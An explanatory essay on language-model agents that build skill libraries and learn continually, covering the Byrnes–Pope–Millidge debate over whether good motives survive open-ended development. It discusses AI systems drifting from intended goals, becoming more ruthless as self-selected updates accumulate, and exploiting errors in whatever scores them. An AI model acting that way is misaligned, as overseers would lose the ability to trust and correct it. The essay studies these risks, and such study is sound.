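# Language-model agents that choose what to learn and build up their own skills

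## What it means for a language-model agent to teach itself

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a task in a loop. At each step it takes in the current state, acts through tools or code, and looks at the result. A basic agent retains nothing from earlier tasks when it starts a new one. Some agents, however, save methods that worked, choose their own practice tasks, or rewrite parts of the software they run on. Researchers describe these agents as self-improving, lifelong or open-ended learners.

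*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which puts general-purpose language models in control of robot arms, gives a simple example of an agent teaching itself. In one task, the agent had to move some cream cheese into a basket, but its grasp failed. It reviewed the attempt and concluded that it had not established the table's height. The depth camera gave an uncertain reading, so the agent lowered the gripper until it touched the table, recorded a height of about 0.446 metres, and used that number for its next grasp. The procedure for measuring the height this way is a short program that the agent can keep. When a task ends, the agent reviews its records and writes a package containing instructions, notes on what went wrong and the code it ran. At the start of a later task, it reads brief descriptions of the saved packages and loads up to three.

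On ten simulated household tasks, the packages raised the first-attempt success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 27.5% to 52.5% and cut its average time from 94.5 minutes to 35.9. In that comparison, the agent always had a package from the same task, made with a different starting set-up. When Xie and colleagues supplied only a package from another task, Sol still improved, from 30% to 44%, while Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 60% to 56%, though it finished much sooner. The robot therefore gets better at tasks it has done before, but it is less clear how much this helps with other tasks.

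### The model and what surrounds it

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory until it meets some stopping condition, but not when someone calls it only once. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the saved skills and the code that runs the loop. For the cheese-moving robot, the harness includes the software that moves the arm and the rule that triggers a review at the end of a task.

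A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Agent builders usually keep these weights frozen after training, meaning that they don't change while the agent works. The robot's model had the same weights before and after it found the table, so the model learned nothing that lasted. The larger system keeps what it learned in a folder.

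The folder contains a skill, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines as a reusable procedural artifact of limited scope that covers when to act, how to act, what tends to go wrong and how to tell when the job is done. *SoK* (2026), a second survey, defines a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the conditions under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the criterion for stopping, and R is an interface through which an agent can call the skill again. By this definition, a tool is simpler than a skill, since it is a single operation with a fixed interface. A plan is used only once, and a memory records what happened but the agent can't run it.

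A skill is often just a text file. *Working with Skills*, Nous Research's user guide to the open-source agent Hermes, has a template with headings for when to use the skill, the procedure, the pitfalls and a final check. Hermes starts each session with a list of skill names and short descriptions, and opens a full file only when the task seems to need it, so the library can grow without overloading the model with text.

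Hermes can also write such files unasked. For CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a tester asked Hermes to fix a broken data-analysis script without mentioning skills. After 14 tool calls, the script ran and Hermes had written a new skill file on cleaning data for machine learning. The file gives basic advice, such as inspecting data types and handling missing values. It is hard to see what this adds for a model that had just worked it out unaided, and the tester did not test this on a second broken script. Working code may be more useful than such advice, at least to some models. When Xie and colleagues removed the code from the robot's skills and left the text, Sol's first-attempt success rate fell from 67.5% to 15%, but the rates of the other three models they tested barely changed.

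### Three places to keep a lesson

An agent can hold on to something it has learned in its context window, in stored files or code, or in the model's weights.

The context window is the text a model can take in at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of the agent's actions. The model can use anything in it immediately, without training. *SoK* points out that what the agent learns while working is lost when the window is cleared, unless the agent saves it elsewhere.

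Fitting an agent's whole history into a longer context window may not help it learn. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 166 office-style tasks, such as repairing spreadsheets and extracting figures from scanned documents, grouped into families that share a workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.65% of the tasks with no help from earlier ones, and 71.08% when it wrote skill files after each task and carried them forward. When it instead got the full record of its earlier attempts as extra text, it completed only about half of the tasks. This is one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that turning experience into a procedure helps in a way that storing the transcript does not.

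Most agents that teach themselves keep their lessons in files and code. A file lasts until someone deletes it, people can read it, and another model can use it. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), written for the agent-software company LangChain, divides these files and code into two layers: the harness that every copy of an agent shares, and the instructions and skills that configure it for one user or team. In the coding agent Claude Code, the harness is the program itself, and the second layer is the user's own file of standing instructions and folder of skills. (Chase calls the second layer "context", an unfortunate name because it is stored in files and outlasts any context window.) A bad edit to the harness does more damage because it affects every copy of the agent.

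Weights are the hardest place to store something deliberately. Training a model on new material tends to degrade what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Chase lists as open. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights? (2026)* describes a small-scale test in which researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence, writing each one into weights already altered by the earlier facts, and checked whether the models could still use the earlier ones. Repeating a fact did not work well. The models were better at applying it to unseen questions when the training examples expressed it in varied forms.

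Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Changes to the weights don't always outlast changes to files, however. Chen and colleagues describe methods that adjust the weights during use but whose effects last only for the session, whereas changes to skills and harness accumulate indefinitely.

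Continual learning is the usual name for learning that happens during use and lasts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treats it as a problem of managing context, which assumes that the first two places are enough.

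### Choosing, keeping and changing the learner

The phrase "an agent that teaches itself" can mean that the agent chooses what to learn, keeps what it has learned, or changes its own learning mechanism. These abilities are largely unrelated, so having one does not give an agent the others.

In *SkillFlow*, the agent chooses which skills to keep but not which tasks to practise. Zhao and colleagues fix the curriculum, or sequence of practice tasks, with eight or nine tasks in each family, in order of difficulty. The agent starts with an empty skill library. After each task, it receives a description of what it got wrong and then adds, revises or deletes skill files. GPT-5.3 Codex consulted its saved skills on 85% of tasks, yet its score fell from 52.41% to 46.39%. Zhao and colleagues found that a wrong skill tends to carry its error into later tasks. Nearly every model could write skills, but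 those that improved were mostly the ones that could repair bad skills.

Agents differ in how much they choose what to learn. The robot chose to investigate the height of the table, but only because people had told it to move the cheese. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, chooses more, because it proposes its own next task. But an agent could in principle propose tasks all day and retain nothing, so choosing tasks is not enough for it to teach itself.

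A self-modifying agent also has layers, and it may be able to change only some of them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own source code, but its model's weights stay frozen and people fix the procedure for selecting which version to modify next. "Rewrites itself" is accurate for such a system, but it can suggest that the agent changes more than it does, so it is useful to ask which parts a self-modifying agent cannot change.

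Few of these agents can change their evaluator, which is whatever determines that one version or output is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues use this as their main distinction between systems. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator. What they call open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, and has no fixed outside standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed belong to the bounded kind.

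### What "open-ended" means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that differs from Chen and colleagues' usage and does not mention evaluators. Under this definition, a system is open-ended from an observer's point of view if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

The formal version concerns prediction. Suppose an observer has seen the first t products of a system and tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error and E for its average over chance. The two conditions are:

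- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, some later product will always be harder to predict, but each extra product the observer learns from makes the later ones easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues give a research lab as an example of a system that passes the test. Its papers are the products, and a student at another lab is the observer. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones. A television showing random static fails because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then has nothing new to learn, however different each frame looks. Switching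 the television to random channels makes its output novel again but not learnable, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

By the same reasoning, Hughes and colleagues conclude that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset. But they allow that a system built on such a model could still be open-ended. The model's output depends on its context, so the system might use the context to keep recombining ideas, given some external measure of which results are valid. An agent with a skill library and a test suite is roughly this kind of system.

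A system can meet the definition of "open-ended" even when a fixed evaluator judges its results. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets it for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. Yet the rules of Go decided every game, so in Chen and colleagues' terms its improvement was bounded.

Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Because every experiment ends, none can show that development continues without limit. An experiment can show at most that development has not yet started to level off, and any claim about whether it later would has to rest on argument.

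### The comparison with a brain

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would work by the same broad algorithms as human intelligence. The term comes from the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who explains in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that such a system need not copy the brain or have spiking neurons, a body or consciousness, and that its motives could be radically nonhuman. It would learn continuously from experience and plan with a model of the world. Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between the safety problems it would raise and those of language models. That separation seems less clear for a language-model agent that explores, accumulates skills and revises its own code, since from the outside it looks like a learner that develops. If the resemblance is more than superficial, some of the difficulties Byrnes associates with a future kind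 of AI may already be appearing in language-model agents. Otherwise, we will learn little from today's agents about how a brain-like one would behave.

Curiosity, development without a fixed limit, and goals that shift with learning would make a brain-like AGI hard to predict. There are three answers to whether these agents' learning has those features. One is that it doesn't, and can't while the weights stay frozen, because a language model's real understanding has to be in its weights, as Byrnes argues in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A more hopeful answer is that skills, notes and rewritten code can build on one another indefinitely, along what Zhang and colleagues call "a path that unfolds into endless innovation". The third, which Chen and colleagues' survey supports, is that such agents improve as far as some evaluator can reliably tell better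 from worse, and stall or go wrong beyond that point.

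## The case that unlimited development needs a brain-like learner

Byrnes bases his doubts about language-model agents on a theory of how people learn. He thinks the brain contains a general learning algorithm, steered by built-in drives, and that this design, hardly changed, took humanity from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that learned the same way could also keep developing without a fixed limit, and its designers would struggle to predict what it would end up wanting.

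### A learner and what steers it

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026). The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters start with random values. Its outputs are useless at first (they might make the animal twitch) and gradually become helpful with experience.

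The genome builds the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, with the species' instincts already in place, such as goosebumps in the cold, so this subsystem doesn't learn from scratch. It also sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. A human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so two similar learning algorithms end up doing very different things. Byrnes calls this example oversimplified, but machine learning has a close parallel, since the same algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on the reward.

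The drives behind these rewards are cruder than the goals people pursue. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. A detector in the brainstem triggers this reaction. The genome can't wire the reaction to the mouse's visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent the shape. For the same reason, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to ideas like debt or popularity. A person's goal of getting out of debt comes from innate drives and a great deal of learning. Someone who built an AI this way would write its drives, and the AI would later form its goals through learning.

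It is unclear how much of this neuroscience is right. Byrnes notes that a region made up mostly of learning tissue accounts for 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs, which suggests that flexible intelligence needs a large learner. But these percentages are little evidence about which algorithm the tissue runs. One could accept the two-part picture and still think that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world, roughly as a language model does. On that view, language models mostly lack the steering, and engineers might be able to add it without inventing a new kind of learner.

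### Why curiosity comes first

A curiosity drive is a built-in reward for novelty, surprise or learning, separate from any outside task. Byrnes lists it among the few drives that general intelligence plausibly requires. He points to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that learning programs failed at until researchers gave them a form of curiosity.

Byrnes argues that a learner that knows nothing about the world or itself can't know that exploring is useful, so it needs a drive that rewards it for exploring. He then imagines a knowledgeable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information and surprising results because experience had taught it that this helps with inventing things. At that point, he thinks, its designers could probably turn the drive off.

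Curiosity alone would also be undirected. A purely curious AI might study the shapes of clouds forever, or the intricate patterns generated by a simple mathematical rule called Rule 110, and never take an interest in people or technology. Byrnes therefore suspects that a young AGI would also need a drive to pay attention to certain things, much as the human brainstem seems to direct newborns' attention to faces and speech.

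A language model is past the stage at which Byrnes thinks the drive is needed. Before it acts as an agent, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including advice on when and how to look things up. A mature brain-like AGI might also explore only because its task calls for it, so exploring for that reason doesn't set a language-model agent apart.

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need curiosity to work, but not kindness. Some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack the usual social instincts, such as guilt and compassion, yet they understand the world perfectly well, so he concludes that intelligence doesn't depend on these instincts. He expects developers to leave kindness out unless someone works out how to build it and persuades them to include it.

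### Mathematicians in a locked building

Drives explain what a learner aims at, but not how it could keep improving indefinitely. Byrnes takes up that question in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate over whether an AI's abilities could leap ahead of its good behaviour. He imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data.

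AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without new data. But its built-in chess simulator detected checkmate, so it always received feedback on which side had won. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs by computer, can provide similar feedback in mathematics. As far as Byrnes knew when he wrote his review, no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. An AI has since done so, but his argument doesn't depend on this. People built modern mathematics from nothing without proof assistants, and he asks how they could tell they were making progress.

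His answer has three ingredients, which he also finds in evolution and in science:

- Generation produces new ideas or variations.
- Selection keeps the good ones.
- Accumulation builds new ideas on top of those that were kept.

Generation alone produces a buildup of nonsense unless people sort it. A learner with all three can go arbitrarily far beyond what it started with, as people have since ancient Egypt.

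Selection can work by experiment or by discernment. An experiment brings in new evidence from outside. Evolution relies entirely on experiment, since variations arise and the failures die out. Byrnes uses "discernment" to mean judging from within whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything else one knows. He borrows the word from a series of essays on mathematical talent that includes Alexander Grothendieck as an example. Grothendieck felt like a "dumb ox" beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, but he had an extraordinary ability to tell which concepts made sense, and he used it to rebuild the foundations of a large part of mathematics.

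The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a more mechanical account in a comment under his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He wrote that a learner can teach itself in any field where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it, by making many attempts, scoring them and training on the best. Byrnes objects that this leaves out the most important part, which is that discernment also improves with practice, even when nothing outside confirms the learner's judgements. Pope allows in the same comment that a learner's ability to judge might improve as it gets better at producing. They differ over how far such improvement can go without an outside check, and neither offers a measurement.

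Mathematics is also a favourable example for Byrnes. As Pope points out, a result is easier to verify than to find, and the people in the building can check each other's proofs line by line. Byrnes raises a version of this objection himself, in the voice of a cynic who says that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy have few decisive tests and have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He replies that this has "a kernel of truth" but goes too far, because most progress combines experiment with the discernment to know which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. He adds that in every science, some people get far more lasting progress out of each measurement than others do. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds that the data he needs is already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

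This is good evidence that discernment makes experiments more productive, but weaker evidence that discernment alone could sustain progress for long outside mathematics. One commenter on the review gave religion as a counterexample, because people have argued about it for millennia, yet the best predictor of a person's religion is still the one they were born into.

### What released models lacked

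Byrnes accepts that language models have some discernment. Chatbots can give a decent answer about whether an idea is plausible, and reasoning models often stop partway through a problem to question their last step. But in 2025 he judged that publicly available models did not have generation, selection and accumulation together "to any significant degree", because their selection didn't accumulate. A person who realises that a belief is false can drop it for good, and the next edition of a textbook leaves out ideas that turned out to be wrong, so students learn from the improved version. He could find nothing similar in released models.

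He hedged this, allowing that language models might have all three ingredients within a year, or that OpenAI's unreleased models might already be developing them. His main argument requires only that some future AI will have all three.

Byrnes's list of places where a language model could accumulate anything included the context window and training but not files. That omission matters for agents with skill libraries. An agent that deletes a faulty skill is doing a textbook editor's work on a small scale, and some of the models in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark could repair their skills this way. By early 2026, Byrnes also considered "scratch pads" inadequate because they leave the weights unchanged.

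By then, language-model agents could do more than Byrnes would have guessed. He had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, since even chess programs keep getting better at chess, and said instead that they will never match a brain in particular respects. He thinks they get most of their ability from imitation. A model first learns to predict what a human writer would put next, then produces what it predicts. Developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers, but Byrnes thinks this adds relatively little. He cited research suggesting that when a model trained this way solves a problem at the first attempt, the model before reinforcement learning could usually have solved it within a thousand attempts. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while he estimates that the earlier training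 contributes hundreds or thousands of bits.

If he is right, agents should do well on tasks that resemble something in their training data and struggle as tasks become less like it. In software, almost everything people ask for resembles something in that data. He presents this as an outsider's view. He doesn't work at an AI company, says he is no expert on what language models can do, and had not yet tried the coding agents when he said this.

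Byrnes illustrates what he thinks is missing by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a comparable position, alone on a planet, invented science and the global economy. He doubts the models would build up new knowledge in the same way. Nobody can run this test, and Byrnes himself calls it "an insane example".

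A more practical question is whether each generation of models could gather experience and train the next on the best of it. Byrnes expects this to fail in the long run. The models would make mistakes, training would lock them in, and later models would reason from them confidently, each generation getting "dumber and dumber". One reply was that experiments and human reviewers could filter the material first. That might well work, but the selection would then depend on experiments and some human judgement, so it wouldn't show that the models can manage without outside help.

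Another objection is that learning without new data isn't a special obstacle. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in 2023, Byrnes asked a critic to imagine spending a week trying to come up with a good AI experiment, either by reading random AI papers at one second per word or by following whatever seemed promising and stopping to think. The critic agreed that a person would learn far more the second way, but argued that with the methods of the time, an AI learned more efficiently by predicting text, so companies had little reason to try anything else until they ran short of data. Once they did, the critic expected steady progress rather than a sudden jump. This objection counts against an abrupt change more than against Byrnes's list of ingredients, and Byrnes too would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run".

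### The story of Ev

Byrnes uses a story to explain why a learner with all three ingredients would surprise the people who made it. Ev, a clever but not all-knowing demigod, designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means success at passing on genes, including through relatives. She cannot make them want this explicitly, so she gives them drives that tend to produce it. Injuries hurt, sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry, and new places are interesting. She tests her design in the Africa of the time, adjusts it until people behave as she hoped, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

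People's evolved drives still work, since people like sugar and avoid pain. But people also eat ice cream and explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or about which tattoos they have. Others change how their bodies and brains work, using Ozempic to reduce their hunger, Adderall to change their attention and contraceptives to avoid having children. People also don't want as many descendants as possible, since men aren't offering their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

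A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested in and the ones it meets later. It usually comes from outside, as when the climate cools or a new species arrives, but here the humans caused it themselves. Their discoveries gave them options that had not existed during Ev's tests, their old drives led them to choose among these in new ways, and their choices led to further discoveries. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Ev could have run her tests in ancient Africa for much longer without finding out what people would do with a freezer or a games console. The developers of a brain-like AGI would have the same problem, because their tests before release could cover only the options the AI had then.

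Byrnes prefers this story to the more common comparison between AI training and evolution. Programmers write a learning algorithm and its rewards, as Ev does, and the learning that follows is more like a human lifetime than like natural selection.

The story gives more reason to expect surprise than disaster. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who have both written about whether humans abandoned evolution's goal, argue in effect that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes replies that the question has no true answer because Ev is made up. If people one day replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. A commenter noted that some behaviors have survived every change so far. People still avoid injury, even though the dangers now include cars, and an AI trained strongly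 against killing people might keep avoiding it just as reliably.

Ev also stays away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AI and step in. Byrnes concedes that close supervision "really changes the mental image".

### Whether good motives keep up

Researchers have argued about whether an AI's good motives would survive such changes, usually by asking whether alignment or capabilities generalise further. Alignment means having the goals that people intended, and generalising means carrying over to situations unlike those in training. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better. The usual reason given is that an AI with false beliefs about physics will see its predictions fail, but an AI with the wrong goal can pursue it successfully without finding any evidence against it.

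Pope doesn't think human history supports this. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, whereas humans began to pass much of it on through culture. Pope argues that this dramatic change could happen only once, and that language models already learn from human culture. Byrnes answers that culture also needs people to pick out the good ideas and build on them, and that they are still doing so. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would come back to an even bigger shock.

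Pope and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, think alignment should generalise further than capabilities because people can judge outcomes that they couldn't bring about. Byrnes uses himself as an example, saying he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against it. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to inventions that no human has thought of.

Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) gives several reasons for the claim in its title. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When developers train a language model on human feedback, the part that scores its answers is often a small addition to the main model, which suggests that judging answers is easier than producing them. An AI can also assume that something is bad when it isn't sure,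 but it has no similar safe default when it isn't sure how to achieve something.

Pope said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that wanting to be good in the future is much simpler to learn than being good in every particular case. He had tested this informally by offering OpenAI's models an imaginary button that would make them hate humans, along with the argument that pressing it would be a good idea if they hated humans. An early model, text-davinci-001, accepted this argument, while GPT-4 rejected it on the grounds that preferences it might have later were no reason to press the button now.

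Much of this shows that an AI can know what people want, which is different from being motivated by it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that confusion about what supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good behaviour do so. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an AI, and that a capable one might find and exploit errors in whatever scores it.

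OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on documents that favoured either aligned or misaligned behaviour. The choice of documents affected its results on tests resembling them, but made no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. These are early results for one model and one method, and the model wasn't discovering anything for itself. Still, if good behaviour can fail to carry over from documents to ordinary chat, it may not survive the much larger changes that Byrnes has in mind.

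Byrnes agrees that an AI with a robust wish to be helpful could apply it very widely, but he doubts that the wish would stay robust while the AI kept changing its ideas and options. People can supervise today's models closely because people still do most of the selecting and accumulating, and he doesn't expect that to last. Developers might do better than Ev by making the right goal explicit in the AI's mind, but the goal would have to survive an unlimited series of discoveries. He leans pessimistic about that, "although who knows". He is less sure whether an AI could make discoveries for a technical task without also rethinking its own desires, and calls this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

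His other worry is that human preferences aren't always a good guide. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries far more risk than benefit. An AI that only followed their wishes would help with the research, and to talk them out of it, an AI would need some other basis for its judgement. One way around the problem, which he calls a cop-out, is to build AIs with human-like social drives and accept whatever conclusions they reach on reflection, much as people already hand the world to their children without knowing what the children will want.

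Pope has since become more confident. In *AI Alignment Is Solved*, he told Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". Byrnes doesn't count current models' good behaviour as evidence either way, because he attributes it to their imitation of people and thinks the dangerous transition has yet to begin. This makes his view hard to test on today's agents. One commenter replied that if progress is continuous, the trouble shouldn't arrive without warning.

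In early 2026, Byrnes was more specific about what would happen if language models did learn to update their weights indefinitely with knowledge they had produced themselves. Some process would have to select which updates to keep. If it kept the ones that led to good results, he expects the models would become more effective and more ruthless as they gradually lost the habits they had picked up from people. If it ignored results, he expects the models would just get worse.

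## The case that language-model agents can develop without a fixed limit

Byrnes's doubts are mostly about what a single model can do while its weights stay the same. People who expect more from language-model agents tend to have in mind a larger system that also includes a growing store of code and notes and, in some versions, the company that trains the next model. Their oldest argument predates useful language models and comes from computer scientists who wanted programs to keep inventing things, as evolution does.

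### Stepping stones

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) contrasts two routes to general AI. On the usual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and eventually have to work out how to combine them. Clune proposed an AI-generating algorithm instead, a program that would search for the whole design. It would have to improve three things that people normally design: the learner's architecture, its learning algorithm, and its training environments. He argued that learned solutions have often replaced hand-made ones in machine learning, and that evolution, a fairly simple process given a vast amount of time, has already produced general intelligence once.

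A search like this needs some way to decide what to keep. Clune and two frequent collaborators, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, think that scoring candidates for intelligence and keeping the best fails for ambitious goals, because the things that lead to a breakthrough rarely resemble it. One of Clune's examples is the microwave oven. A king who wanted faster cooking and paid only people who could already heat food a little faster would have got better stoves. The microwave oven came out of radar research, after an engineer working with the tubes that generate microwaves noticed that a chocolate bar in his pocket had melted. The three researchers call such earlier discoveries stepping stones. Since nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter, they recommend keeping whatever is new and interesting, even if it has no use yet.

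Stanley's team found some support for this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites among random variations. Stanley once started from an alien face that another visitor had saved, noticed that its eyes had begun to look like wheels, and ended up with a car. When Brian Woolley and Stanley later gave a program some of the site's pictures as targets and had it keep whichever images looked most similar to them, it couldn't reproduce the more complicated ones.

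POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, did something similar without human visitors. It generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it returned to flat ground it did better than the original. POET also produced walkers that could complete difficult courses on which direct training failed.

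This is good evidence that a varied collection helps a search avoid dead ends, but weaker evidence that the search will keep finding new things indefinitely. POET's courses consisted of slopes, gaps and stumps, which limited what a walker could learn. The stories from the history of technology are also subject to selection bias, because people remember the useless result that later proved useful and forget the thousands that never did.

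Clune anticipated the problem of small worlds and suggested describing environments in a form that could express any possible environment. Computer code comes close, and language models can write it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped create, applies the stepping-stone idea to an agent's own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, from which new versions can branch.

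### A usable sense of what is interesting

Allowing a search to produce any program makes it harder to decide what to keep, because almost all possible programs are worthless or trivial. Visitors to Picbreeder dealt with this by ignoring dull pictures. Automatic systems had to use a formula that measured, for example, how different something was from everything before it or how fast the learner was improving. A search can satisfy these formulas without producing anything interesting. For instance, a walker could practise forever on hills of slightly different heights, each technically new and suitably difficult.

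In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune propose using a language model to make this judgement. The model has learned from a huge amount of text in which people discuss what is worth doing, what is boring and what is more of the same, so it can recognise a trivial variation that no one thought to rule out. They used the model's judgements to filter a learner's practice tasks. If this works more generally, an automatic search could select what is interesting much as Picbreeder's visitors did, at a scale that no group of visitors could match.

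This proposal is in tension with the argument it is supposed to complete. The most important stepping stones are often ones whose importance people missed, and a model that has learned people's tastes may miss it too. A frozen model's taste also does not change, while Byrnes thinks that discernment improves with practice. A loose filter that removes only obvious repetition would avoid some of these problems but keep more junk.

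### Adding memory and self-directed learning

Seth Herd, who spent more than two decades studying how the brain carries out complex thought, reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. In *Real AGI* (2024), he attributes human abilities to several brain systems that make one another more effective. He thinks a language model already provides most of what these abilities require, and that developers can add the rest fairly easily: deliberate reasoning, thinking about its own thinking, autonomy, and continuous learning.

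Herd counts at least four kinds of continuous learning in people and matches each to a counterpart in an agent. Working memory corresponds to the context window. Memory for particular events corresponds to a searchable store of text, which he thought existing agents implemented poorly. An agent would need weight updates from experience to learn facts and habits gradually, and training on feedback during use to learn from reward. By his count, agents in 2024 had "one and a fraction" of the four.

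He expects rapid improvement because these abilities would strengthen each other. An agent that has reasoned its way to a method can store it and start from it next time, which frees its reasoning for something harder. It can also store better ways of reasoning. With enough autonomy, it can set its own subgoals, including finding out what it needs to know. One commenter added that the closer such a system gets to full competence, the more it can help its builders finish it.

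Another commenter thought Herd was underestimating the work of connecting the parts. The commenter argued that the connections would have to be learned rather than written by hand, and that agency "is not sequence prediction + a few hacks". Herd had worked on two projects that joined components of this kind and agreed that it had been a nightmare, but he replied that it gets easier when one component is intelligent enough to operate the others. The cheese-moving robot, in which a general-purpose model operates the arm, supports his reply. When the two discussed this in 2024, neither was convinced that language-model agents were useful for anything yet. Such agents are plainly useful now, so the objection is much weaker.

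It is less clear that the abilities reliably strengthen each other, since an agent that builds on stored conclusions also builds on stored mistakes, as some agents did in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. Readers can't check part of Herd's case, because he withheld his idea for a better memory system for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. He hopes that self-teaching agents will learn badly at first, so that people have time to notice what is happening, and he doesn't recommend rapid improvement.

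### Good notes instead of new weights

Herd's list includes weight updates, which nobody knows how to do reliably while an agent works. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that agents can mostly do without them. In its proposal, the model writes two kinds of notes after each task. Short memories, such as which language a company prefers, always stay in its context, and much longer documentation stays on disk until needed. Coding agents already work roughly like this.

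The essay attributes their uneven results to the difficulty of writing good notes. The model has to separate what it learned on the job from information it already had, then predict how a new copy of itself will interpret the notes. Models also have to learn when to ignore stored notes. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to mention a note about apples whether or not it was relevant, while Claude did not bring it up.

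Training could improve this. A model would finish a task and write notes, which would then go to new copies working on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The model's reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model not to use notes where they don't apply. The author had not tried this proposal, but it requires no new kind of training.

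The essay also estimates how long the notes could keep growing. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read) and a task needs half of it. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company might have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, compress them and continue adding to them. If the notes grew by only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last more than a year.

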